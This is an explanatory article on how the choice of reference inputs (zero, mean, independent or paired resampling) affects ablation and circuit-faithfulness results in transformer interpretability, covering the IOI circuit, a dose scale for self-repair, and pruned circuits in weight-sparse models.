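# How the choice of reference inputs shapes mean and resample ablation results

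## Ablation, circuits and where replacement values come from

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. One of its basic experiments is ablation, in which researchers run the network on a prompt, overwrite the values that a chosen part produces, and look at how the output changes. If the output barely changes, the part probably didn't matter much for that prompt. In most current work, the replacement values come from running the same network on other inputs, called reference inputs, which are drawn from a reference distribution. Two teams can ablate the same part of the same model on the same prompts and disagree about whether the part matters because they used different reference inputs.

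### The model as a graph

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer adds to these vectors through two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token position to a later one, and MLP blocks, small feed-forward networks, transform the vector at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream at a position as the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far, and as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means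 a higher probability that the token comes next.

An activation is the value a component produces on a given prompt, such as the vector an attention head adds at the last token. Activations change from prompt to prompt, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

Because the stream is a sum, a late component receives the output of every earlier component, not only the layer just before it, so researchers draw the model as a directed graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output. Even a small model has a large graph. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of the early work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) report about 32,000 edges for it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

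### What goes in the gap

To ablate a component *A*, a researcher runs the model on the prompt under study, *x* (the clean prompt), replaces *A*'s activation *A(x)* with some other value *a*, and lets everything downstream recompute. The importance of *A* is the model's score on some metric without the intervention minus its score with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives essentially this definition under the name activation patching, and adds that *a* usually comes from a run on a modified input and is sometimes zero or a mean. The measured importance therefore depends on *a* as well as on *A*.

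Suppose a head's output along one direction averages 10 and varies between 9 and 11 depending on the prompt. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is outside the range the later layers normally receive. Mean ablation sets it to 10, which removes the variation but keeps the average. Resample ablation sets it to its value on one other input, say 9.4.

Zero ablation needs no reference inputs, but zero has no special meaning in the model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that later components may rely on a head's average output as a built-in offset, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero ablation for its main experiments, but it acknowledges that zero is arbitrary and repeats the experiments with means as a check.

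Mean ablation avoids that problem, but the researcher must choose which inputs to average over. Averaging over web text gives a different vector from averaging over 100 near-identical test sentences, so "we mean-ablated the head" is incomplete unless the researcher names the distribution.

The case for resampling comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing precisely stated hypotheses about what a network computes. When people say that a component doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that it carries no information about this prompt that the task needs, not that the model would work with any value there. *Causal Scrubbing* argues that the direct test is to insert the component's activation from a randomly chosen other input. That value has the usual properties of the component's activations but no connection with the correct answer for *x*.

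"Resample ablation" has since acquired a second meaning, which causes confusion. In the Redwood sense, the replacement comes from another input drawn at random, without regard to *x*. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) follows that usage but also mixes token positions. It draws one activation at random from a pool covering every token position in 96 prompts, so a value from the second word of one sentence can replace the value at the last word of another. In the second sense, each clean prompt is paired with a copy that has one chosen detail changed, and the replacement comes from that copy. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the term this way in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, as does *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, reserve the term for interventions from counterfactual inputs and cite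 the Redwood work for it, although the Redwood definition requires only a random different input.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses separate names and formulas for resampling from a random input and resampling from a partner prompt. Below, "independent resampling" means the first and "paired resampling" means the second. The partner is called the counterfactual prompt or, in some papers, the corrupt prompt.

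| Ablation | What replaces *A(x)* | Does the replacement depend on *x*? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No |
| Mean | The average of *A* over a reference distribution | No |
| Independent resampling | *A(x′)*, with *x′* a random draw from a reference distribution | No |
| Paired resampling | *A(π(x))*, with *π(x)* the counterfactual prompt built from *x* | Yes |

The last column matters because a replacement that depends on *x* can still carry information about *x*. A partner prompt usually shares all but a few tokens with the clean one, so the swap preserves most of what the component encoded and tests only the detail that differs. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as the technique's main strength. For example, patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" identifies the parts of the model that process the landmark, but not the parts that detect an English sentence about a location.

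Other replacements include activations from a run with random noise added to the token vectors, and the fitted constant used in Li and Janson's optimal ablation.

### Circuits and the faithfulness test

Ablating one component at a time gives a list of parts that seem to matter. Researchers usually want to go further and find a circuit, a subset of the model's nodes and edges that performs some task. To test a proposed circuit, they run the model on prompts from the task, ablate everything outside the circuit (its complement) at once, and compare the output with the full model's. If the circuit performs the task, the task behaviour should remain. The degree to which it remains is the circuit's faithfulness.

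Two metrics are common for this comparison. The logit difference is the model's score for the correct answer token minus its score for a chosen wrong one. The KL divergence measures how much the ablated model's probabilities over all possible next tokens differ from the full model's, and is zero only when they match. The logit difference ignores anything that raises both answers' scores equally, which helps when the task is choosing between them. It can also mislead, because an ablation that damages the model indiscriminately may lower the wrong answer's score and look like an improvement. KL divergence counts every change in the probabilities, including changes unrelated to the task.

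Many recent studies then rescale the result so that 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than a model with everything ablated, the so-called empty circuit. With *m* for the metric, *C* for the circuit, *M* for the full model and ∅ for the empty circuit:

faithfulness = (*m(C)* − *m(∅)*) / (*m(M)* − *m(∅)*)

Mueller and colleagues use this form with counterfactual inputs, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it with means. The reference inputs determine the replacement values for components outside the circuit in *m(C)* and for every component in *m(∅)*, but they don't affect *m(M)*.

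### The indirect object task

The standard worked example is indirect object identification, or IOI, on GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small does the task well. Over 100,000 examples it preferred the correct name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. (A difference of that size on a single prompt puts the odds at about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name.)

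They proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

For reference inputs, Wang and colleagues built the ABC distribution. It uses the same templates but fills the name slots with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Because no name repeats, the sentence has no single plausible answer, but its grammar is unchanged. They decided against averaging over the IOI prompts themselves because every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, and the average would have kept information about that repetition, which the circuit is supposed to detect.

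"Interpretability in the Wild" used the ABC prompts in two ways. The circuit search used paired resampling, patching activations from each IOI prompt's corresponding ABC prompt along particular paths. The pairing was loose by later standards because partners shared a template but none of the names. The evaluation of the finished circuit used means over ABC prompts instead, with a separate mean for each template and token position, since the fifth word may be a verb in one template and a name in another. The replacement therefore depends slightly on the clean prompt, through its template, so the "No" in the table's second row doesn't quite hold for the best-known mean ablation in the field.

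With every attention head outside the circuit mean-ablated in this way, the average logit difference fell by 0.46, from 3.56 to 3.10. The circuit therefore recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, the figure that later work usually cites. This is the ratio of the two values, without subtracting the logit difference that remains when all heads are ablated. If that remainder had been 1.0, for example, the rescaled formula, which subtracts it from both values, would have given 82%. The experiment left the MLP blocks running normally, so "everything outside the circuit" here means attention heads only.

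A high score does not guarantee that a circuit is complete, either. Wang and colleagues also scored a deliberately naive circuit that lacked the "backup" heads, which take over the copying when researchers ablate the usual ones. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's.

### Other choices, and three kinds of reference

The choice of reference inputs is one of several that affect an ablation score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. Their own re-tests of the IOI circuit gave scores well away from 87%. Researchers have to decide how finely to divide the model (layers, heads, single neurons) and whether to ablate nodes, which changes what every later component receives, or edges, which changes the input of one receiver. They can ablate at all token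 positions or only at some. They can insert reference activations into a clean run to see what breaks, or clean activations into a reference run to see what recovers. These two methods can give different results: when either of two components is enough for a task, removing one has no effect, while restoring one has a large effect. Researchers also have to choose a metric and whether to intervene on the circuit or on its complement. Any of these choices can change a score substantially. For example, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, report that keeping all outgoing edges of a circuit's nodes, instead of only the edges the search had selected, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A fair comparison of reference inputs has to hold all these other choices fixed, and published comparisons don't always do so.

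The reference inputs in the literature fall into three families. The broadest is ordinary pretraining text. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes an ideal in which an irrelevant node could be set to any value it took during pretraining without harm, but uses the mean in practice. A narrower choice is other prompts from the same task, such as a few hundred IOI sentences with different names. The narrowest is a counterfactual partner for each prompt, which Mueller and colleagues fix in advance for every example in their benchmark. Pretraining text and task prompts can each supply either an average value or the value from a single random draw. Counterfactual prompts can supply the value from the clean prompt's own partner or an average over many partners, called the counterfactual mean, which is what produced the 87%.

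## What a reference distribution removes and what it keeps

According to Miller and colleagues, mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the reference distribution and preserve information that is constant across it. If every reference input is an English sentence in which one person hands something to another, the replacement value still encodes whatever the component normally encodes about English and about handing things over. The ablation removes only what the component encodes about the particular names, places and objects, because those differ from sentence to sentence. This is often useful, since a researcher studying how a model picks a name usually doesn't want to study its grammar as well.

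### Three parts of an activation

Take a component's activation along one direction and split it into three parts:

*a(x)* = *g* + *t* + *p(x)*

Here *g* is the average activation over ordinary pretraining text, *t* is the task's average minus *g*, and *p(x)* is the activation on prompt *x* minus the task's average. Any activation can be split this way, so the split assumes nothing about how the model works. Suppose a head's output averages 1 over pretraining text and 4 over the task's prompts, and equals 6 on prompt *x*. Then *g* is 1, *t* is 3 and *p(x)* is 2.

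| Replacement | Value | Shared by all text (1) | Shared by the task (3) | Specific to the prompt (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Pretraining mean | 1 | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Random pretraining text | say −2 | Kept | Replaced | Replaced |
| Task mean | 4 | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Random task prompt | say 3 | Kept | Kept | Replaced by −1 |
| Counterfactual partner | 2 | Kept | Kept | Replaced by −2 |

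The last row looks more destructive than it would be in practice, because a real activation has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and a close partner prompt leaves most of them nearly unchanged. Counterfactual prompts can also remove some of what the task's prompts share, as the ABC prompts do by dropping the repeated name.

Which parts to remove depends on what the researcher wants the circuit to explain. In a LessWrong post about their paper, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include the machinery that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only the choice between names. Jason Gross pointed out in a comment that a mean over web text should serve the first purpose as well as zero ablation does, and Joseph Miller, the paper's first author, agreed that the wording had been imprecise. In the table's terms, zero ablation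 and the pretraining mean both remove *t* and differ only in what happens to *g*.

The difference in *g* can still determine a result. The LessWrong post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes a search for the attention head behind one feature of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Zeroing one head cut the feature by 57%, while setting the same head to its mean raised it by 7%. This suggests that the head adds a roughly constant amount, which the feature needs but which doesn't determine when the feature is active. A zero far outside the head's normal range might also disrupt some later computation and produce the same pattern. The author had half-drafted a write-up of the head as a clean circuit before running the second test, and did not try resampling.

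Mean and resample ablation keep any information that is constant across the reference prompts, even if the researcher didn't intend to hold it constant. If all the prompts have the same length or verb, information about length or verb remains after the ablation, even when the task depends on it. In one tiny transformer compiled from a known program, some of the information the task needs occurs in every input, so resampling never changes it.

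A mean can also keep some information about a feature that varies across the reference prompts. Suppose the head outputs 6 on prompts of one class and 2 on prompts of another. An even mix gives a mean of 4, which is equally far from both. If three quarters of the reference prompts belong to the first class, the mean is 5, so every ablated run gets a value closer to that class's output.

### Averaging before or after the model runs

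Under the three-part split, a mean and a random draw from the same distribution are similar because both keep what the reference inputs share. Their effects on the output can still differ, even on average.

The model outputs *f(a)* when the component's value is *a* and everything else comes from the clean prompt. Mean ablation first averages the component's value over the reference distribution to get E[*a*], then runs the model once to get *f*(E[*a*]). Running the model on every reference value and averaging the outputs gives E[*f(a)*]. Resample ablation with a single draw *a′* gives *f(a′)*.

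Suppose an activation *a* is 2 on half of the reference inputs and 6 on the other half. A later neuron uses a ReLU, a common rule in neural networks, to output *a* − 4 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If we replace *a* with its mean, 4, the neuron outputs 0. If we replace it with a single random draw, the neuron outputs either 0 or 2. Over many draws, the outputs average about 1. These three methods use the same reference inputs but give different estimates of what the neuron does without information about the prompt.

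The bend in the ReLU causes the gap between 0 and 1. If the neuron computed *a* − 4 for every input, the draws would give −2 and 2, which average to 0, the output at the mean. For a smoothly curved *f*, the gap is roughly half the curvature times the variance of the reference values, so a more varied reference distribution tends to widen it. The mean may also be a value that the component never takes, as in this example, where no input produces a 4.

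Ablating several components at once can open a gap between the result of using mean values and the mean result, even when each component enters linearly. Suppose a later step multiplies two components, as attention does when it compares one position's vector with another's, and both equal 2 on half of the reference inputs and 6 on the other half. The products are 4 and 36, which average 20. Replacing each component with its mean gives 4 × 4 = 16. Taking each component's value from a separately drawn input also gives 16 on average, because the two values no longer vary together. Researchers who resample a whole complement therefore have to decide whether to take all the replacement values from the same reference input, which can change the score.

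In a comment on Miller and colleagues' post, listed in LessWrong's *All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies*, Gross asked whether anyone would ever really want mean ablation except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. Miller replied that resampling takes no more compute, since both methods just swap in a different value, and that one reason to prefer means is that a resampled value "biases the model toward some particular corrupt output". Gross then explained that the question was about a form of resampling that runs the model on all the reference values, which takes more compute. On this view, E[*f(a)*] is the quantity of interest, and the mean and a single draw are both attempts to approximate it with less compute.

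Gross's target seems right for someone who wants to know how the model typically behaves when a component carries no information about the prompt. Resampling then has a clear advantage, because scores from many independent draws average out to E[*f(a)*], while mean ablation stays at *f*(E[*a*]) no matter how many prompts the researcher tests. In the ReLU example, a thousand resampled runs would average close to 1, while a thousand mean-ablated runs would all give 0. Miller's objection matters more when the researcher wants a single ablated run to behave as though the information were missing, because a draw replaces that information with information from another prompt. Li and Janson call this spoofing, as opposed to deletion.

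Miller and colleagues give an example from a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. With mean ablation, the model's accuracy is 33%, which is chance. With resample ablation it is 0%, because the replacement values push the model towards a particular different sport. The 0% also depends on where the replacements come from, so it is weaker evidence for Miller's side than it looks. If the donor athletes were a random sample spread evenly over the three sports, a third of them would play the right one, and accuracy should be near 33% again. Most of the gap seems to come from using donors who play a different sport, and little from the order of averaging.

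Ablating with a mean over only a few prompts falls between resample ablation and mean ablation over many prompts. An average of *n* independent draws has 1/*n* of the variance of one draw, so the mean of a small reference set still depends noticeably on which prompts it contains. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score rose as they averaged over more ABC prompts. They hypothesize that noisy means push the model towards particular wrong answers, while means over more prompts only remove the information.

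### Placing every replacement on one scale

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these replacement values on a common scale. They start from a pair of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false one, and look at the component's value on each. The midpoint of the two values stands for what the prompts share, and the difference stands for what distinguishes them:

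*m* = (*a(x)* + *a(x′)*) / 2

Δ = *a(x′)* − *a(x)*

A replacement value *v* then has the dose

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

At λ = +1 the component keeps its clean value. At λ = −1 it has the partner's value, and at λ = 0 it has the midpoint of the two, which favours neither prompt. Below λ = −1 its value goes past the partner's, so the component signals the opposite class more strongly than the partner prompt does.

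The head discussed earlier has *a(x)* = 6 and *a(x′)* = 2, so *m* = 4 and Δ = −4. The right-hand column gives the doses when the prompts are swapped, so that *x′* is the one under study.

| Replacement | Dose for *x* (clean value 6) | Dose for *x′* (clean value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Balanced task mean, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pretraining mean, 1 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |

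The bottom two rows are surprising for methods meant to delete information. On *x*, zero ablation leaves the head's output twice as far from the midpoint as a full swap with the partner would. On *x′*, it leaves the output further from the midpoint than the clean value was, so the head signals its own class more strongly than before the ablation. Both effects come from the constant parts of the activation. Zero and the pretraining mean would be neutral if the midpoint equalled them, but a component that specialises in a task can have a midpoint far from either.

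The balanced task mean does better, but only on average. The formula divides by Δ, so the dose can be very large when the component barely distinguishes the two prompts in a pair. For example, if another pair has values of 5.0 and 4.6, the same mean of 4 gives the first prompt a dose of −4. Ahmad and colleagues measured mean-ablation doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. An unbalanced reference set also shifts the doses systematically. If a fraction *q* of the set belongs to the same class as the prompt, the average dose is 2*q* − 1. The earlier three-to-one mix has a mean of 5, so it gives *x* a dose of +0.5.

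Independent resampling from a balanced set of task prompts is equally likely to pick a donor of the same class as the original prompt or of the opposite class. A same-class donor gives a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing, and an opposite-class donor gives a dose near −1, which is a full swap. The average dose is about 0, but few individual runs are close to that. If the donors are ordinary text, the average dose is the same as with the pretraining mean, and individual doses vary around it.

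This can vary a lot between heads with the same job. Ahmad and colleagues computed the doses that mean ablation gives to two heads in the IOI circuit that copy the correct name to the output. The median dose was about 0 for both, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs for one head and 8% for the other.

### Apparent self-repair

Ahmad and colleagues built the scale to study self-repair. When researchers ablate an important component, later components often change in ways that partly restore the output, so the ablation understates what the component was doing. The IOI circuit's backup heads are the standard example. Ahmad and colleagues argue that in the cases they studied, the later components were already counteracting the ablated one, and ablation simply removed what they were counteracting. On this account, the later components in those cases were not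 a reserve that switches on when something breaks, as the name "backup" suggests.

Their main experiment used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged short factual statements true or false. The experiment paired each true statement with a false one that had a different attribute of the same type. The analysis kept only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. The metric was the average logit of the right answer's tokens ("true", "True" and so on) minus that of the wrong answer's. In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on this metric.

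They then picked out smaller units of the network whose output weights raise or lower words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". The units were single neurons, or single directions in the output of an attention head or MLP block, and 81 of them lay downstream of a core. For each one they measured two things in sequence. They set the core to a chosen dose, and then, inside that altered model, they gave the downstream unit its value from the partner prompt and recorded how much the margin fell. A positive fall means the unit was supporting the correct verdict, and a negative one means it was opposing it. If backups switch on only when the core fails, a unit's contribution should stay flat as the dose drops and then start to rise at some threshold. If the unit responds all the time, its contribution should follow a line:

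contribution = *own* + γλ

Here *own* is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A unit with negative γ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the core.

A line fits reasonably well. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested them at +½ and −½, where the predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A significant slope doesn't guarantee a good fit, however. In the simplest version of the model, with one intercept per unit, the line explains less than a fifth of the variation for several of the 68. The high share of counterweights also reflects how the researchers chose the units, and they don't present it as a general ratio.

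The choice of reference affects how much self-repair a researcher finds. For example, one Gemma neuron that raises the token "wrong" has a fitted line with an *own* contribution of about −0.20 and a slope of about −0.65. It therefore contributes −0.85 in the clean model (λ = +1), which works against the verdict, −0.20 at λ = 0, and +0.45 at λ = −1, which supports the verdict. A researcher who compared only the clean and swapped runs could think the neuron had started compensating for the ablation, but the same slope describes it throughout. For this neuron, patching the core from the partner prompt produces twice the apparent repair that neutralising the core does.

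Reading the effects of zero and mean ablation off the same line is less safe. In the experiments, the core moved by equal amounts in opposite directions on the two prompts. With the invented head above, a dose of +½ would set it to 5 on *x* and 3 on *x′*. Zero or mean ablation gives the core the same value on both prompts, so it no longer distinguishes them. Ahmad and colleagues apply the line directly to these ablations in their main text, but in an appendix they conclude more narrowly that a replacement that ignores the prompt's class can remove the part of a unit's contribution that depends on the core's contrast, but can't reverse it. Zero or mean ablation could bring the Gemma neuron up to about −0.20. Only a replacement that depends on the prompt's class, such as the partner's value, could turn it into a supporter.

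For GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues used the published IOI circuit, so other people had chosen the task and the heads. Their pairs were IOI sentences with the two names exchanged, and the core was the two copying heads from the dose measurements. Ten heads of interest lie in later layers, where a change to the core can reach them. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights, and Wang and colleagues had labelled five of those seven as backups. The strongest by far was a head that McDougall and colleagues had identified as suppressing whichever token the model is about to predict. Two of the remaining heads barely responded to the core. The last had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also held the suppressing head fixed, because that head had been passing it much of the core's signal. The result is suggestive but somewhat fragile, since refitting without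 the clean run made two of the ten heads lose significance and one head that the core can't reach gain it.

The weights provide further evidence that the coupling exists before any ablation. In all four large models, the units whose input weights align best with the core's output tend to have the steepest slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The alignment correlates about as well with the units' effects in the clean model, so it isn't specific to the slope.

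None of this rules out backups that switch on under ablation. The main experiment covers one task, with the answer read at one token, and Ahmad and colleagues say that a component with almost no coupling in the clean model could still become active under ablation. Normalisation is another possible source of self-repair. Transformers rescale the residual stream before computing the logits, so removing a large contribution can give everything left in the stream a larger effect on the logits. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that this explains at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked, but they warn that the estimate doesn't carry over to ablations that delete a component's output, because those shrink the stream in a way that their swaps don't.

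Ahmad and colleagues also limit the linear law to doses between λ = −1 and λ = +1, where the core's values stay between those of the two prompts. At more extreme doses the response flattens out, and only 10 of the 68 units stay on their lines past a full swap. The two test doses are also inside this range, so they show that the response is smooth but don't prove that it is exactly linear. In the worked example, the partner's value and the balanced task mean fall within the range, while the pretraining mean and zero, at −1.5 and −2, fall outside it.

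## Means over pretraining text

The broadest reference distribution in common use is the text on which the model trained. To find a node's pretraining mean, a researcher runs the model over a sample of that text, records the node's activation at every token, and takes the average:

μ = (1/*N*) Σ *a*(*x*, *t*)

The sum runs over every position *t* in every sampled document *x*, and *N* is the total number of tokens. Ablation then sets the node to μ at every position of every prompt. Separate averages for each position matter for templated prompts like the ABC sentences, but in ordinary text they should be nearly equal except near the start of a document. An average over a million tokens barely changes if a different million are sampled, so the choice of corpus matters more than the sample size.

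Ablating with the pretraining mean removes the information that the task's prompts share, so it tests whether the circuit can do the task without the rest of the model supplying information about the kind of text. With means over web text, for example, nothing outside the IOI circuit indicates that the prompt is a story about two people and a gift.

How much a circuit must include when ablated with a pretraining mean depends on the corpus. For a model trained only on Python, the mean still carries whatever all Python code has in common, so a circuit for closing a string doesn't need a component that recognises code. A circuit for the same task in a model trained on the whole web might need one.

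### Where it parts from zero ablation

Gross remarks that a web-text mean should work as well as zero ablation. This holds best for nodes that average close to zero over ordinary text, because the two interventions are then almost the same. If a node's average is large, zero ablation may force the circuit to include the node just to supply that constant. Zero ablation should therefore usually give larger circuits than mean ablation.

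*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes up to 30% of the self-repair of direct effects to normalisation, and reports that this effect is more pronounced with zero ablation.

In the LessWrong search for the head behind one autoencoder feature, zeroing the head cut the feature sharply and mean ablation did not. This may not contradict Gross's remark, because the mean came from the same 2,000 synthetic prompts on which the author measured the feature, rather than from pretraining text. Each prompt contained a pair of tokens and later a repeat of the first one, so the mean kept whatever the head normally adds on repeated sequences. A pretraining mean might have removed much of that. The two methods did agree on another head in the same layer, where ablating the head cut a different feature by about 30% with either method.

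### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

The most developed use of pretraining means is in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero (in the sparsest, only about one in 1,000 is nonzero). Each neuron then connects to only a few others, so a person can trace a computation by hand.

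The models trained on Python code written by two OpenAI language models, so the means are averages over synthetic Python, not web text. The corpus has 10 billion tokens of simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens meant to resemble Python more generally, though some smaller experiments used only the simple part. Gao and colleagues don't state how many tokens went into the means or whether they averaged each position separately. They specify that deleting a node freezes its value at every position of every prompt.

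The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

The pruning procedure gives each node an adjustable number. If the number is positive the node stays, and otherwise the procedure freezes it at its mean. Training adjusts the numbers to minimise

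task loss + *c* × (number of nodes kept)

where *c* sets the price of a node. A keep-or-delete decision has no useful gradient, so the procedure substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. It then looks for the number of nodes at which the task loss reaches 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right token. A final step rescales and shifts the pruned model's logits, and the researchers write that they are unsure whether this is principled. They also tuned the procedure's settings separately for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time.

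The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer produces one signal that detects an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the prompt. A circuit for counting nested brackets had 7 nodes and 4 edges after the researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate.

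In the string circuit, the head's query, the vector that determines where it attends, seemed to be the same on every prompt. Fixing it at a constant across the whole pretraining distribution raised the model's loss by 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per token, while zeroing it raised the loss by 1.47 × 10⁻⁴, more than five times as much. The head depends on having a query but hardly on the query varying between prompts, and zero ablation can't separate the two effects because it removes both the query and its variation.

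Gao and colleagues would ideally replace deleted nodes with any value from pretraining, but early tests showed that circuits had much more trouble performing well under that condition, so they use the mean as a compromise. One objection is that means can push a model into states it never normally reaches. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the deleted nodes, and that even then the unfamiliar state should hurt performance much more often than it helps. A mean-ablated circuit is therefore unlikely to look better than it is. When they instead deleted the circuit and left everything else running, performance collapsed.

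Their case against paired resampling is more persuasive. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a replacement taken from the partner contains the same name. The test therefore never disturbs the part of the model that copies the name to the end of the prompt, and a circuit can omit that part without scoring worse. A pretraining mean removes the name, so the circuit has to include that part. In their early experiments, paired resampling made good scores easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying.

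The best evidence for any of these circuits comes from a test that uses no replacement values. The bracket circuit measures nesting by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, which suggests two ways to make it fail. A very long list should dilute the average, and stray open brackets in an earlier comment should inflate it. Both methods worked on the full, unpruned model, and the first also worked on dense models of similar ability. The circuit therefore led to correct predictions about the whole network, though this supports only the bracket circuit.

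### The case that the circuits are unfaithful

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on SimpleStories, a corpus of simple English stories. The main result mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on a pronoun task and a simplified IOI task, but only two of them did on a third task, predicting question marks. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then tested whether they matched what the full models were doing.

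In one test, the pruned model had to predict "is" after a sentence opening containing a male name, such as "when leo went to the woods", and "when" after one containing a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this nonsense task with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes, but 30 is still very few for a task there was no reason for the model to learn.

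Other circuits solved real tasks differently from the full model. In the full model, one head attended strongly to the earlier name, while in the pruned model the same head attended equally to every token. The pruned circuit still worked because its only remaining value nodes responded strongly to names and weakly to everything else. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the pruned one.

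The clearest failure came on prompts slightly outside the pruning set. The simplified IOI prompts look like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", and the pronoun should match the first name's gender. The two names always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could also get the right pronoun by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 produced circuits that used only the shortcut and gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

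All of these tests used zero ablation, whereas the OpenAI work used pretraining means. Drori switched because zero ablation gave much smaller circuits at the same loss in all but one of the comparisons, the reverse of what the argument about constants predicts. A commenter on the post was surprised and wrote that "in our experiments we generally found the opposite". Activation sparsity might partly explain Drori's result. These models force most activations to zero at many points, so zero is a normal value for many nodes, while the mean may be one they rarely take. That doesn't explain the commenter's experience, and the disagreement is unresolved.

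Normalisation probably also helped the small circuits. Drori found that pruning shrank the residual stream before the last normalisation step, which then amplified the few remaining contributions. Holding the normalisation factors at the full model's values made the circuits much larger. On the same-gender prompts, this change improved one model's circuits but worsened another's, so amplification isn't the only problem.

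In hindsight, Drori thinks that means might have given more faithful circuits, though these would have needed around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The critique shows that this kind of pruning can go badly wrong, but not that the published OpenAI circuits are wrong. Drori also limits the conclusion to the pruning method, not weight-sparse training. Later work on the models themselves is more encouraging. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in OpenAI's coding model and in Drori's models, and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, unlike those in dense models.

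Another comment on the post describes a problem with both zeros and means. In a large network, a search for nodes to delete can find sets of important nodes whose errors cancel. Suppose freezing node A lowers the right answer's logit by 2 and freezing node B raises it by 2. Freezing both leaves the logit unchanged, so pruning can discard both even though the model relies on each. With thousands of nodes, the search can exploit a vast number of combinations.

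This weakens the OpenAI team's main defence of the mean. Unfamiliar values may well hurt more often than they help when someone picks the nodes in advance. But pruning searches for sets of deletions that leave performance intact, so it will favour the cases where they help. The reverse test doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that the model needs the circuit, but the model may also need some of the nodes that pruning removed.

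The commenter, who had seen similar trouble in work that breaks a network's weights into simpler pieces, proposed a tougher test. After choosing the circuit, the researcher runs a second search for the subset of the remaining nodes whose ablation does the most damage. A faithful circuit should still work when that subset is ablated. In the example, the second search would select A but not B, and freezing A alone would lower the logit by 2. If the search could select a different subset for every prompt, it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise, so the commenter's group limits it to one subset per batch.

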